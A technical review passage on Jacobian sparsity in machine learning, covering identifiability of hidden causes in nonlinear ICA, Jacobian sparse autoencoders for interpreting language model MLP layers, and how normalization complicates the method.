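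Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss more linear. This and the seemingly contradictory finding from Szymkowiak and colleagues can both hold, because the first is about the absolute curvature of the loss, while the second is about the error in the representation relative to a prediction that was itself shrinking.

A penalty can also be based on how much the output changes within a neighborhood of the input, instead of on the derivative at one point. Lunk and colleagues penalize the largest harmful change in the network's output within distance ε, divided by ε. This ratio approaches the L1 norm of the gradient as ε shrinks. On CIFAR-10, their method did slightly better than adversarial training in robust accuracy and gradient sparsity. But it loses the main practical advantage of a gradient penalty, because it requires searching for the worst perturbation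 of each image.

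## When a sparse Jacobian can recover the true hidden causes

A sparse Jacobian can help recover the hidden causes of a dataset, whereas robustness mostly requires a small Jacobian. Suppose a few unknown quantities, such as the height of a lamp and the angle of a chair, determine each image in a collection. Let x = g(s), where s is the vector of causes, x is the observations (here the pixels) and g is an unknown nonlinear map. Given only x, we want a code that contains the causes.

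Many wrong codes fit the data as well as the true causes do. If s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians, then so are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. A decoder that undoes this 45-degree rotation and then applies g produces the same distribution of images. The same construction works for causes with other distributions, because we can convert each one to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. More data can't distinguish the right model from the wrong ones, because they all produce the same distribution.

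A model is identifiable if every other model with the same data distribution has the same causes, apart from differences we agree to ignore. Here we ignore reordering the causes and applying an invertible function, possibly nonlinear, to each one separately. For example, a code that contains the cube of the lamp's height counts as correct, but one that contains the sum of the lamp's height and the chair's angle does not.

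Recovering independent causes from a nonlinear mixture is called nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA). Many methods make the causes identifiable by using extra information about each example, such as a class label or a time stamp. Assuming sparsity can make them identifiable without labels.

### The argument from sparsity

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, proved that the causes are identifiable under four main premises:

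1. The map g is smooth and invertible, with as many observations as causes.
2. For every cause, there is a set of observations that have only that cause in common. The paper calls this structural sparsity.
3. The Jacobian of g varies enough across inputs that mixing causes cannot cancel a dependency everywhere.
4. The learned map fits the data, and its Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the Jacobian of g.

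An entry counts as nonzero if it is nonzero at any input, so these premises concern one pattern for the whole dataset. Premise 2 holds exactly when no cause's set of affected observations lies inside another cause's set. Despite the name, most entries can be nonzero. For example, if there are 100 causes and 100 observations, and each observation depends on all causes but one, with a different cause left out each time, 99% of the entries are nonzero and the condition still holds.

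The proof compares the true Jacobian J with the learned one, Ĵ. By the chain rule, Ĵ = JT, where T contains the derivatives of the true causes with respect to the learned ones. The learned code is correct if T has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column.

Since T is invertible, we can pair each true cause with a learned cause that it depends on, using each learned cause only once. By premise 3, an observation that depends on a true cause also depends on every learned cause that the true cause depends on. So for each nonzero entry of J, Ĵ has a nonzero entry in the same row and the paired column. By premise 4, Ĵ has no other nonzero entries, so the two patterns are the same up to the order of the columns.

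Suppose a true cause k also depends on the learned partner of another true cause, r. Then r's partner would affect every observation that k affects. Since r and its partner affect the same observations, r would also affect every observation that k affects. Premise 2 rules this out, so T has no extra entries.

In this example, three causes each affect two observations. The second column of the table shows the Jacobian after rotating the first two causes by 45 degrees.

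| | True causes | First two causes rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row for x₁ | (1, 1, 0) | (1.41, 0, 0) |
| Row for x₂ | (0, 1, 1) | (0.71, −0.71, 1) |
| Row for x₃ | (1, 0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71, 1) |
| Nonzero entries | 6 | 7 |
| L1 norm | 6 | 6.24 |

The rotation adds a nonzero entry in each of the last two rows. It removes one from the first row, but only because both causes have a weight of exactly 1 there. If the map is nonlinear and these weights vary with the input, the cancellation fails at some inputs, where the number of nonzero entries becomes 8.

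### Disentangling images before the theorem

Rhodes and Lee had tried an L1 penalty on the generator's Jacobian a year earlier, without an identifiability proof. Their variational autoencoders had ten latents, so they could estimate the full Jacobian with one finite difference per latent. Training took about 2.5 hours, compared with 45 minutes without the penalty. If the coefficient was too large, the model collapsed.

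On small patches of natural photographs, each latent in the penalized model changed a compact area, much as the components of linear ICA do. Without the penalty, the changes spread over the whole patch. On the images of three identical dots, the penalized model represented different dots with separate latents. It also did better at separating four robot arms tiled into one image.

Rhodes and Lee measured disentanglement, the degree to which each latent follows a single true factor. When every factor stayed close to a central value, within a tenth of its range, their model scored significantly higher than six other kinds of autoencoder. Over the full range of positions, its scores were indistinguishable from those of the same model without the penalty.

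This may be because premise 2 of the theorem fails. Each dot affects only a few pixels in any one image, but over the whole dataset every dot can reach nearly every pixel, so the shared pattern is almost completely dense.

### Tests of the structural sparsity theorem

Zheng and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic mixtures with known causes. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each true cause to a learned one and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. MCC was highest for data that met the assumptions, and it stayed stable as the number of causes grew, while the baseline's MCC fell.

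They also trained on 25,000 drawings of triangles and found latents that visibly controlled rotation, width, height and gray level. The theorem doesn't cover these images, because they have 1,024 pixels and only four causes. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) extended the theorem to data with more observations than causes. Structural sparsity is easier to satisfy there, because each additional pixel can help tell two causes apart.

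The 2022 theorem gives no guarantee if even one cause violates structural sparsity. Zheng and Zhang showed that the causes that satisfy it can still be recovered, even if the remaining causes depend on each other. Their result requires an extra label for each example, such as the domain it came from, and the distribution of the remaining causes must vary with that label.

### Partial recovery in diverse dictionary learning

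In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what can be recovered without structural sparsity or labels. They compare any two groups of observations, such as the pixels of two objects. They prove that causes private to one group do not mix with causes private to the other, and that shared causes do not mix with private ones. The theorem again requires the fitted Jacobian to have no more nonzero entries than the true one.

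The second part of this result seems to need an assumption that isn't listed in the theorem. For example, if x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂ + ½ sin s₁, then s₁ is shared and s₂ is private to x₂. The code ŝ₁ = s₁, ŝ₂ = s₂ − s₁ fits equally well, with x₂ = ŝ₂ + ŝ₁ + ½ sin ŝ₁. Both Jacobians have three nonzero entries in the same places, but ŝ₂ mixes the private cause s₂ with the shared cause s₁.

The proof excludes such codes by treating the causes as independent. Requiring the learned causes to be independent too rules out the example, because s₂ − s₁ is correlated with s₁. The same gap affects the paper's condition for recovering every cause. That condition is weaker than structural sparsity, and this example meets it.

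In synthetic tests with 3, 4 and 5 causes, the penalized autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.83, 0.84 and 0.80. The baseline scored 0.38, 0.55 and 0.46, but it was trained on data with fully dense dependencies, so the data differed as well as the penalty. A more informative comparison comes from a sweep over the penalty's coefficient. Setting it to zero gave scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.70, so the penalty itself added between 0.10 and 0.15.

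The researchers also added an L1 penalty on the Jacobian to three existing image models: FactorVAE (a variational autoencoder), EncDiff (a diffusion model) and DisCo (based on a generative adversarial network). They compared this penalty with an L1 penalty on the latents themselves. The table gives the DCI disentanglement score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each latent carries information about only one factor.

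| Model | Dataset | No penalty | L1 on latents | L1 on Jacobian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactorVAE | Shapes3D | 0.484 | 0.477 | 0.575 |
| | Cars3D | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| | MPI3D | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
| EncDiff | Shapes3D | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| | Cars3D | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.256 |
| | MPI3D | 0.676 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| DisCo | Shapes3D | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.712 |
| | Cars3D | 0.319 | 0.294 | 0.320 |
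| | MPI3D | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.324 |

The Jacobian penalty improved eight of the nine scores. But each result averages only three runs, and every gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the unpenalized model's scores. I read this as weak evidence of a small benefit.

### Identifying a translation from one matched pair

Shrestha and colleagues apply the theorem to translation between two kinds of images, where the "causes" are the pixels of the source image. Because these pixels are visible, they can also remove the remaining ambiguity about order and scale. Structural sparsity narrows the possible maps to reorderings and separate rescalings of the pixels. Requiring the translated images to have the same distribution as real target images leaves finitely many rescalings. For example, a variable whose distribution is symmetric around zero can only stay the same or change sign. A single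 matched pair of source and target images then rules out every wrong combination of order and scale with probability one.

When rotating handwritten digits by 90 degrees, the sparse-Jacobian method, with one matched pair, had a root-mean-square error of 0.20. A method that used the label of every digit had an error of 0.35, and CycleGAN, a well-known method that uses no labels, had an error of 0.60. This task suits the theory unusually well because a perfect rotation has a very sparse Jacobian.

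The method needed ten matched pairs to translate drawn edges into photographs of rotated shoes. Its perceptual distance was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the method with labels and 0.38 for the best of the others. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for more pairs to imperfect optimization and to data that only roughly meet the assumptions. One likely violation is that edges don't determine a shoe's color, so no exact invertible map exists.

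### Causes that affect everything or have identical patterns

Some causes, such as the overall brightness of a photograph, affect every observation. Such a cause affects every observation that any other cause affects, so structural sparsity fails for all the other causes. According to the proof, brightness can still be recovered, but it can leak into the latents for the other causes, as s₁ leaked into ŝ₂ above.

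If two causes affect exactly the same observations, the recovered version of each can contain some of the other. Rhodes and Lee expect their penalty to add little on images of a single robot arm, where the main factors all move the same object. Zheng and colleagues give the example of several microphones placed close together in a safari park, each of which records almost every animal. They also point out that a simple mechanism need not be sparse. For example, countless rays of sunlight affect a shadow's angle, all in nearly the same way.

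Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, prove identifiability for some maps with completely dense Jacobians. Their proof uses how strongly each cause influences each observation, instead of which influences are zero. Roughly, each cause must dominate at least two observations, raising one and lowering the other, and the rows of the Jacobian must spread out widely. For example, eight observations with the Jacobian rows (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9) meet this condition.

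One method limits the L1 norm of each row of the Jacobian and maximizes the volume spanned by its columns. Rotating a code away from the true causes makes some rows exceed the limit, and shrinking them to fit reduces the volume. The method requires at least twice as many observations as causes, which is realistic for images.

### Counting entries in theory, adding them up in practice

The theorems use the number of nonzero entries, but the experiments penalize an L1 norm, and the two measures can favor different codes. For example, two independent standard Gaussian causes, s₁ and s₂, could produce five observations. One observation responds only to s₁ and another only to s₂, each with weight 1. The other three respond to both causes, with weights that vary with the input between (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). This example satisfies structural sparsity.

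The true Jacobian has 8 nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 7.7. After a 45-degree rotation it has 10 nonzero entries, but an L1 norm of at most 7.07. Minimizing the L1 norm would therefore select the rotated causes over the true ones, even though the true ones give fewer nonzero entries. This happens because most observations depend on the two causes almost equally.

The 2022 experiments depart further from the theorem by penalizing the Jacobian of the inverse map, from x to the learned causes. The inverse of a sparse matrix is often dense. In the three-cause example, all nine entries of the inverse are ½ or −½, so its L1 norm is 4.5. The rotated code's inverse has only six nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 3.62, so minimizing this penalty would select the wrong code.

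### Noise

The theorems assume that x is an exact function of s. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* notes that standard methods can extend its results to additive noise. In its synthetic tests, such noise lowered the MCC by about 0.01 or less. General noise is harder to handle because it can combine with the causes in ways that are difficult to separate, and proofs that cover it need stronger assumptions. No penalty can recover information about a cause that the noise or the map has destroyed.

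### Which assumptions could we check in a language model?

For a language model, x would be an activation vector and s the model's true features, if it has a definite set of them. We could measure how well a learned code reconstructs x and whether its latents are independent. We could also compute the learned decoder's Jacobian at many tokens to see how much it varies and whether any latent's pattern of nonzero entries is contained in another's.

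Another test is to train the code several times from different random starts. If the features are identifiable and each run finds the sparsest fit, the codes should agree up to order and rescaling. If they don't, an assumption or the optimization has failed. Agreement is weaker evidence, since an L1 penalty could lead every run to the same wrong code.

Several assumptions already look doubtful for ordinary SAEs:

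- The theorems allow at most as many causes as observations, but an SAE usually has far more latents than the activation vector has coordinates.
- *Diverse Dictionary Learning* assumes that every combination of cause values has positive probability density, but most SAE latents are exactly zero at any given token.
- Premise 3 needs a Jacobian that varies with the input, but an SAE's decoder is linear.
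- Structural sparsity depends on the coordinates of x. A neuron is a natural coordinate because the nonlinearity acts on it separately. It is less clear why a feature should leave particular coordinates of the vector passed between layers untouched.

We can't directly check the assumptions about the true map: how many features there are, which coordinates each one affects, and whether the activations determine every feature. A sparse learned Jacobian doesn't show that these assumptions hold, because the penalty would tend to produce one even if they were false.

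*Diverse Dictionary Learning* cites JSAE results as empirical support for its theory. But its theorems don't directly guarantee that a JSAE finds a model's true features, because they require a fixed set of observations on one side of the Jacobian, and a JSAE penalizes the Jacobian between two learned codes.

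## Jacobian sparse autoencoders: sparse connections between the features of a language model

A JSAE makes the connections through an MLP layer sparser without changing the language model's weights. Farnik and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, train one SAE on the vectors that enter the layer and another on the vectors that leave it. The Jacobian penalty pushes the two SAEs toward dictionaries in which each output latent depends on few input latents.

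The two-by-two ReLU network shows how a change of dictionary can do this. At (1, 2), all four entries of its Jacobian J are 1. Let

U = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

and describe the input by the code s = Ux and the output by the code t = Uy. The first number in each code is then proportional to the sum of the two coordinates, and the second to their difference. Multiplying by U twice changes nothing, so x = Us and the Jacobian from s to t is UJU. Both weight matrices in this network equal √2 U, which gives

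UJU = U(√2 U) D (√2 U)U = 2D.

D is diagonal at every input, so each output latent now depends on at most one input latent. At (1, 2) the new Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and its L1 norm is 2 instead of 4. The network still computes the same function. A real MLP layer probably has no solution this simple, because it has several times as many neurons as input coordinates, and the dictionaries also have to reconstruct the activations well.

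A reader commenting on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the first author's post about the work, objected that the method makes the autoencoders' computation sparse and not the language model's, and asked why we shouldn't prune the model's weights instead. Pruning deletes connections, so it produces a different model, and what we learn from that model may not hold for the original. A JSAE describes the original model. But the objection is partly right, because the sparsity depends on both the layer and the dictionaries. The same layer has a denser Jacobian when we describe it with ordinary SAEs.

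### The function between the codes, and the loss

Let x be the vector that enters the MLP layer f, and y = f(x) the vector that leaves it. The input SAE has an encoder eₓ and a decoder dₓ, and the output SAE has an encoder e_y and a decoder d_y. The codes are sₓ = eₓ(x) and s_y = e_y(y). Farnik and colleagues penalize the Jacobian of the function

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ dₓ ∘ τ_k,

where the steps run from right to left. The function takes an input code, applies TopK (written τ_k), decodes the result into an approximate input vector x̂, runs the MLP layer on it and encodes the layer's output.

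Applying TopK to sₓ doesn't change the code, because the input encoder has already set all but k latents to zero, but it does change the derivatives. Without this extra TopK, slightly increasing an inactive latent would change x̂, so each of the roughly 32,000 input latents would have a column of nonzero derivatives. Most of these columns would describe codes with more than k active latents, which the encoder can't produce. The extra TopK sets a slightly increased inactive latent back to zero, so its whole column is zero. The output encoder also ends in a TopK, which makes the rows for inactive output latents zero and leaves only the k × k block between active input and output latents.

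The loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where MSE is the mean squared error, ŷ is the output SAE's reconstruction of y, and J is the Jacobian of f_s. Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over the block, so the last term is λ times the average absolute size of a live entry. This keeps λ roughly comparable between runs with different k. The loss has no term for sparse activations because TopK already fixes how many latents can be active. With λ = 0 it separates into the losses of two ordinary TopK SAEs, which serve as the baseline in the experiments.

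*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* tested about a dozen penalties and found SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) slightly better than L1, but used L1 for simplicity. SCAD has the same slope as L1 near zero and levels off for large entries, so it pushes small entries toward zero without shrinking the few strong connections that the method is supposed to find.

### A closed formula for the live entries

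With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries. A batch of 1,000 tokens has about a trillion entries, which would take 4 terabytes to store as 32-bit numbers. With k = 32, at most 32 latents are active on each side, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. The batch then has about a million such entries, which take 4 megabytes.

Computing those entries with automatic differentiation would take k backward passes through the layer for each token, one per active output latent. Farnik and colleagues instead wrote out the chain rule by hand, which is possible because the layer has only one nonlinearity.

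The layer's own Jacobian is W₂DW₁, with the slopes of the GELU on the diagonal of D. The dictionaries add one linear step on each side. Raising the active input latent j by a small amount δ moves x̂ by δ times the decoder's column for latent j, and the layer turns this into a change in y. The active output latent i then changes by the dot product of that change with the encoder's row for latent i. For all active pairs at once, this gives

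J_active = (E W₂) · D · (W₁ C).

E contains the k active rows of the output encoder, and C contains the k active columns of the input decoder. The formula takes three matrix multiplications, one for each bracket and one to multiply the results together after scaling by D. It gives every live entry exactly, so training needs no random probes, and an L1 penalty is as easy to compute as a squared one.

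Each entry is a sum over paths through the layer's neurons, as in the two-by-two network. The penalty applies to the sum, so it does not limit how many neurons contribute to an entry. An entry can be near zero because no neuron links the two latents, or because hundreds of neurons link them and their contributions cancel.

TopK also keeps the live block the same size at every token, so a program can stack the blocks for a whole batch into one array. With other activation functions, the number of active latents varies from token to token. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* notes that an experimenter would then have to mask the unused entries and decide how to divide the penalty between tokens with many active latents and tokens with few. However, TopK sometimes produces latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret.

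### Why the MLP receives the true activations

Farnik and colleagues first trained the pair by following the definition of f_s. They encoded x, decoded it to x̂, ran the MLP on x̂, and trained the output SAE on the result. Training was unstable because the output SAE's training data shifted whenever the input SAE changed. Early in training, the input SAE reconstructed almost nothing, so the output SAE had no meaningful data to learn from. This problem then fed back to the input SAE through the Jacobian term.

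They now run the MLP on the true x and train the output SAE on the true y, so each SAE learns from vectors that actually occur in the model. The two SAEs affect each other only through the Jacobian penalty.

The loss therefore has no term comparing f_s(sₓ) with s_y. Because f_s starts from the imperfect reconstruction x̂, its output latents can differ somewhat from those of the real layer, even when both reconstructions are good and the Jacobian is sparse. A JSAE pair is thus better seen as a set of coordinates for describing the layer than as a replacement for it. A transcoder, in contrast, is trained directly to predict the layer's output.

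### Training time

Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs each for a JSAE pair and a single ordinary SAE on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens, 32 latents per coordinate and one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The pair took 72 minutes on average and the single SAE took 33. Most of the roughly twofold difference they report comes from training two SAEs instead of one. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes, or 9%.

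The closed formula helps explain why this is so low. The products of the weight matrices with the full dictionaries are the same for every token, so a program can compute them once per batch and look up the active rows and columns for each token. For Pythia-70m, which has 2,048 neurons per MLP layer, the last step then takes 32 × 2,048 × 32 ≈ 2.1 million multiplications per token, about as many as one pass through the MLP layer. Encoding one vector with one SAE of 16,384 latents takes about 8.4 million.

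The number of multiplications in that last step grows with the square of k. At k = 128 it would be 16 times as large, about 34 million per token, and the penalty would no longer be a small addition to the total computation.

### How sparse the connections become

For the main experiments, Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs with k = 32 on 300 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They mostly used layer 3 of Pythia-70m, layer 7 of Pythia-160m and layer 15 of Pythia-410m. The largest dictionaries, for Pythia-410m, had 64 latents per coordinate, or 65,536 on each side of the layer.

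The Jacobian of an ordinary pair of TopK SAEs is already almost entirely zeros, since at most 1,024 of its 4.3 billion entries can be nonzero at any one token. Counting those zeros would make every pair look extremely sparse, so Farnik and colleagues count only entries within the live block. They report the share of these entries that exceed a series of small thresholds, averaged over 10 million tokens. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the share of large entries was far lower for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs, and the results were qualitatively the same for the two smaller models.

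The average absolute Jacobian entry for each pair of latents measures how strong the remaining connections are. It was given earlier for Pythia-410m, and here it is for all three models, measured on 10,000 web documents.

| Model and layer | Median over pairs | Mean over pairs | Mean ÷ median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 | 1.6 |
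| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 2.8 |

The mean exceeds the median in all three models because a minority of pairs have much stronger connections than the rest. This is most pronounced in Pythia-410m, where the strongest connections reach about 0.4, almost 600 times the median.

The table also shows why a fixed threshold makes it hard to compare models. The typical entry in Pythia-70m is just below 0.01, the threshold that Farnik and colleagues use most, while the typical entry in Pythia-410m is about fifteen times smaller than it. This difference may partly come from the scale of the activations in each model. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* suggests dividing each Jacobian by a norm that depends mainly on its largest entries before counting. Dividing by the largest entry, for example, would mean counting the connections that are strong relative to the strongest one. It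 adds that this approach has its own problems, and leaves the choice of measure to later work. One obvious problem is that a single outlier could make all the other connections at a token look negligible.

### What the penalty costs in reconstruction

A larger λ gives a sparser Jacobian but worse reconstructions. Farnik and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by comparing each reconstruction with the original vector. They also replaced the original vector with its reconstruction in the language model and measured how much the next-token predictions worsened, relative to replacing the vector with zeros.

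When λ was small, the pair performed like two ordinary SAEs, and its Jacobian was about as dense as theirs. When λ was above 1, every measure of quality got worse. For a range of values in between, the Jacobian was much sparser and the predictions were only slightly worse. The best value was around 0.5 for Pythia-410m and around 1 for Pythia-70m.

Nearly all of the damage was in the output SAE. The plots used to choose λ for Pythia-410m average the two SAEs' prediction scores, so if the input SAE loses almost nothing, the average shows only about half of the output SAE's loss. The compromise is therefore probably somewhat worse than it looks in those plots, at least for someone who mainly wants to study the layer's output.

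Farnik and colleagues leave the reason for this asymmetry to future work, but the closed formula suggests a possible one. Of the four weight matrices in the pair of SAEs, only the output encoder and the input decoder appear in the formula. (If training takes the slopes in D from the true activations, the slopes don't depend on the SAEs either.) The vectors of the input decoder have a fixed length of one, so the penalty can change only their direction. The rows of the output encoder have no fixed length, and shrinking them shrinks the whole Jacobian. It also shrinks the output latents, and the output decoder can't compensate because its vectors have a fixed length too.

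We can work out the size of this effect for one latent on its own. Suppose its activation would be a without the penalty, and training multiplies its encoder row and bias by c. The reconstruction then falls short by (1 − c)a, so this latent adds

a²(1 − c)² + pc

to the loss, where p is its share of the penalty at c = 1. The minimum is at c = 1 − p/(2a²). With a = 1 and p = 0.2, the latent shrinks to 90% of its proper size. The same kind of shrinkage affects ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty on their activations, and avoiding it was one of the reasons for using TopK. If this explanation is right, the Jacobian penalty brings the problem back on the output side, and SCAD should reduce it, because strong connections would no longer contribute to the push. A researcher could test this by rescaling the output latents after training and checking how much of the lost quality returns.

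Dead latents were also more of a problem in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in the last 10 million training tokens. In Pythia-70m, larger dictionaries reconstructed better but had more dead latents, and the number grew faster in the output SAE than in the input SAE. Raising k reduced the number of dead latents and improved reconstruction. In Pythia-160m, changing λ had little effect on the input SAE but a large effect on how many output latents were dead or rarely active. Shrinkage might contribute here as well, since a latent whose encoder row shrinks more than the others' is less likely to be among the k largest.

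With the same settings at every layer, reconstruction was generally worse in the middle layers than near the start or end of the model. Farnik and colleagues suspect that each layer needs its own tuning. The gain in sparsity also seems to vary with depth. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) found that JSAEs beat ordinary TopK SAEs in the middle layers of a toy model but not in the outer ones.

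### Interpretability of the latents

Sparse connections would be of little use if the latents they connect no longer made sense to a person. Farnik and colleagues tested how interpretable the latents were with an automatic method called fuzzing. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes an explanation of what they have in common. In a second prompt, a model receives that explanation along with passages in which some tokens are highlighted, and judges whether the highlighted tokens activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these judgments.

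JSAEs scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70m and every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m. The first author wrote in a post that JSAEs may have done slightly better, but the difference may not be statistically significant.

Equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because an earlier paper by Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get roughly the same automatic scores as SAEs trained on real ones. A moderate decline in the quality of the latents could therefore easily leave the scores unchanged. Fuzzing also scores each latent separately, so it doesn't measure whether the connections between latents, which the penalty targets, make sense.

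A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* wrote that the paper would be much more convincing if it showed a clear improvement on some interpretability measure or gave a compelling example. The author agreed completely and said the team had lacked the engineering time to run many of the experiments it wanted.

### What the strongest connections link

The paper's appendix contains a few examples. For each model, Farnik and colleagues ranked the pairs of latents by their average absolute Jacobian entry and kept the top 32. They then collected 16-token passages in which a pair's entry was large, and selected several pairs to illustrate the patterns they saw.

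One pair of latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410m concerns negative contractions. Pythia's tokenizer splits "didn't" into "didn" and a second piece that starts with the apostrophe. Both latents are active on first pieces such as "didn", "isn" and "couldn". The Jacobian entry reaches 0.399, so raising the input latent by 1 would raise the output latent by about 0.4.

We can estimate how much of an output latent's activation comes from a connection by multiplying its Jacobian entry by the input latent's activation. This approximates the relation as a straight line through zero, though tests by Farnik and colleagues suggest that most such relations are close to linear. The table gives this estimate for the top passage of each of the five published pairs, all from the same layer. The values are peaks within a passage and may come from different tokens, so each product is an upper estimate.

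| What activates the latents | Jacobian entry | Input latent | Output latent | Entry × input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of negative contractions | 0.399 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| "There", and verbs such as "may" after it | 0.335 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 0.19 |
| Pieces of German names | 0.279 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| The prefix "non-" | 0.253 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Food service | 0.233 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

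For the contractions and for "non-", the single input latent could account for all of the output latent's activation. In all twelve published passages for the contraction pair, the output latent's peak is between 32% and 35% of the input latent's. A person can explain output latents like these by pointing to one input latent.

The pair for "there" has a Jacobian entry almost as large, but its input latent is barely active in this passage, so the connection supplies at most 0.19 of an activation of 4.7. The rest has to come from other input latents or the constant offsets. A large Jacobian entry means that the output would respond strongly to a change in the input latent, but the input latent may still contribute little to the output's current value. Someone tracing a model's behavior usually wants to know what produced that value.

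This distinction may also explain a result that surprised Farnik and colleagues. They had expected the activation of the input latent, the activation of the output latent and the Jacobian entry between them to be correlated, but in a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, the correlations were mostly around 0.1. If the output latent is a linear function of the input latent, the slope is the same at every activation, so the Jacobian entry should have almost no correlation with either latent, however strong the connection is. Linearity does not explain the low correlation between the two activations, but most connections are weak, and an output latent that depends on several inputs will not follow any one of them closely.

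In four of the five published pairs, both latents also respond to the same tokens, and in the fifth, the tokens they respond to overlap. This makes the pairs easy to label but is little help in working out what the layer computes. When "didn" activates one latent before the layer and another after it, the layer might be copying the feature, strengthening it, or writing out a prediction that the next token starts with an apostrophe. We can't tell which from the passages alone. An example of a real computation would be an output latent that is active only when two different input latents are both active. None of the published pairs can show this, because each contains a single input latent. Farnik and colleagues consider interpreting pairs a subtle and complex problem and leave it to future work.

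## Why attention, normalization and gated layers are harder

The closed formula for a JSAE is simple because the two SAEs sit directly on either side of an MLP layer whose only nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A transformer also contains normalization steps, skip connections and attention, and most recent models have gated MLP layers, which multiply two signals together. Farnik and colleagues left all of these out.

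Extending the method can fail in two ways. The Jacobian may take too much computation to evaluate at every training step, or it may be easy to compute but give a poor estimate of the effect of larger changes, such as switching a latent off. Better algebra can reduce the computation, but the Jacobian would still describe only local slopes. Normalization mostly has the first problem, gated layers mostly have the second, and attention has both.

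### Normalization

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) rescales the vector at each token position before it enters an attention or MLP layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Every output coordinate depends on every input coordinate through the mean and σ, so the Jacobian isn't diagonal.

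Fillingham and colleagues estimated how much memory the full Jacobian of each kind of step would take in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose vectors have d = 768 coordinates. They assumed a text of s = 1,024 tokens.

| Kind of step | Example | Memory grows with | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, each coordinate separately | Learned scale and offset | d | 4 kB |
| Linear, mixes coordinates | Weight matrix | d² | 4 MB |
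| Nonlinear, each coordinate separately | GELU, ReLU | s × d | 3 MB |
| Nonlinear, mixes coordinates | LayerNorm | s × d² | 768 MB |
| Nonlinear, mixes coordinates and positions | Self-attention | s² × d² | 2.25 TB |

The LayerNorm figure looks too low, since 1,024 matrices of 768 × 768 entries take about 2.4 GB at 4 bytes per entry. Fillingham and colleagues considered even the lower figure too much for a training loop. They fine-tuned their toy model to replace LayerNorm with DynamicTanh, which computes γ tanh(αx) + β. Because DynamicTanh acts on each coordinate separately, its Jacobian is diagonal and adds only one more diagonal matrix to the JSAE formula.

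Once DynamicTanh replaces LayerNorm, the SAEs describe an altered model. Fillingham and colleagues cite evidence that transformers perform as well with DynamicTanh as with LayerNorm, but models that perform equally well can still compute differently. DynamicTanh is also nearly flat at both ends, and at αx = 3 its slope is 1% of its maximum. A coordinate with a large value therefore looks almost disconnected from the output, even though a large enough change to it would still move the output.

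The swap also seems unnecessary. Let n be the vector after subtracting the mean and dividing by σ, and let **1** be the vector of ones. Raising xⱼ changes nᵢ directly (if i = j), through the mean, and through σ, whose derivative with respect to xⱼ is nⱼ/d. Adding up these effects gives

J_norm = (1/σ) (I − **11**ᵀ/d − nnᵀ/d),

and the learned scale then multiplies each row by a constant. This is a scaled identity matrix minus two rank-one matrices, each of which is a column times a row. Multiplying it by a decoder column c therefore takes only an average, a dot product and two subtractions:

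J_norm c = (1/σ) (c − mean(c) **1** − (n·c/d) n).

For 32 active latents, this takes about 100,000 operations per token, compared with 19 million for multiplying by the full matrix. It requires storing only n and σ, which are 769 numbers, so training avoids the obstacle of storing the full matrix's 589,824 entries.

The Jacobian of a normalization layer still predicts the effect of larger changes fairly well. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean. This Jacobian removes the part of a change that points along the input x and divides the rest by the root mean square of x's coordinates. If we add a vector perpendicular to x and a tenth as long, the normalized result contains 99.5% as much of the added vector as the Jacobian predicts. If the added vector is as long as x, this falls to 71%.

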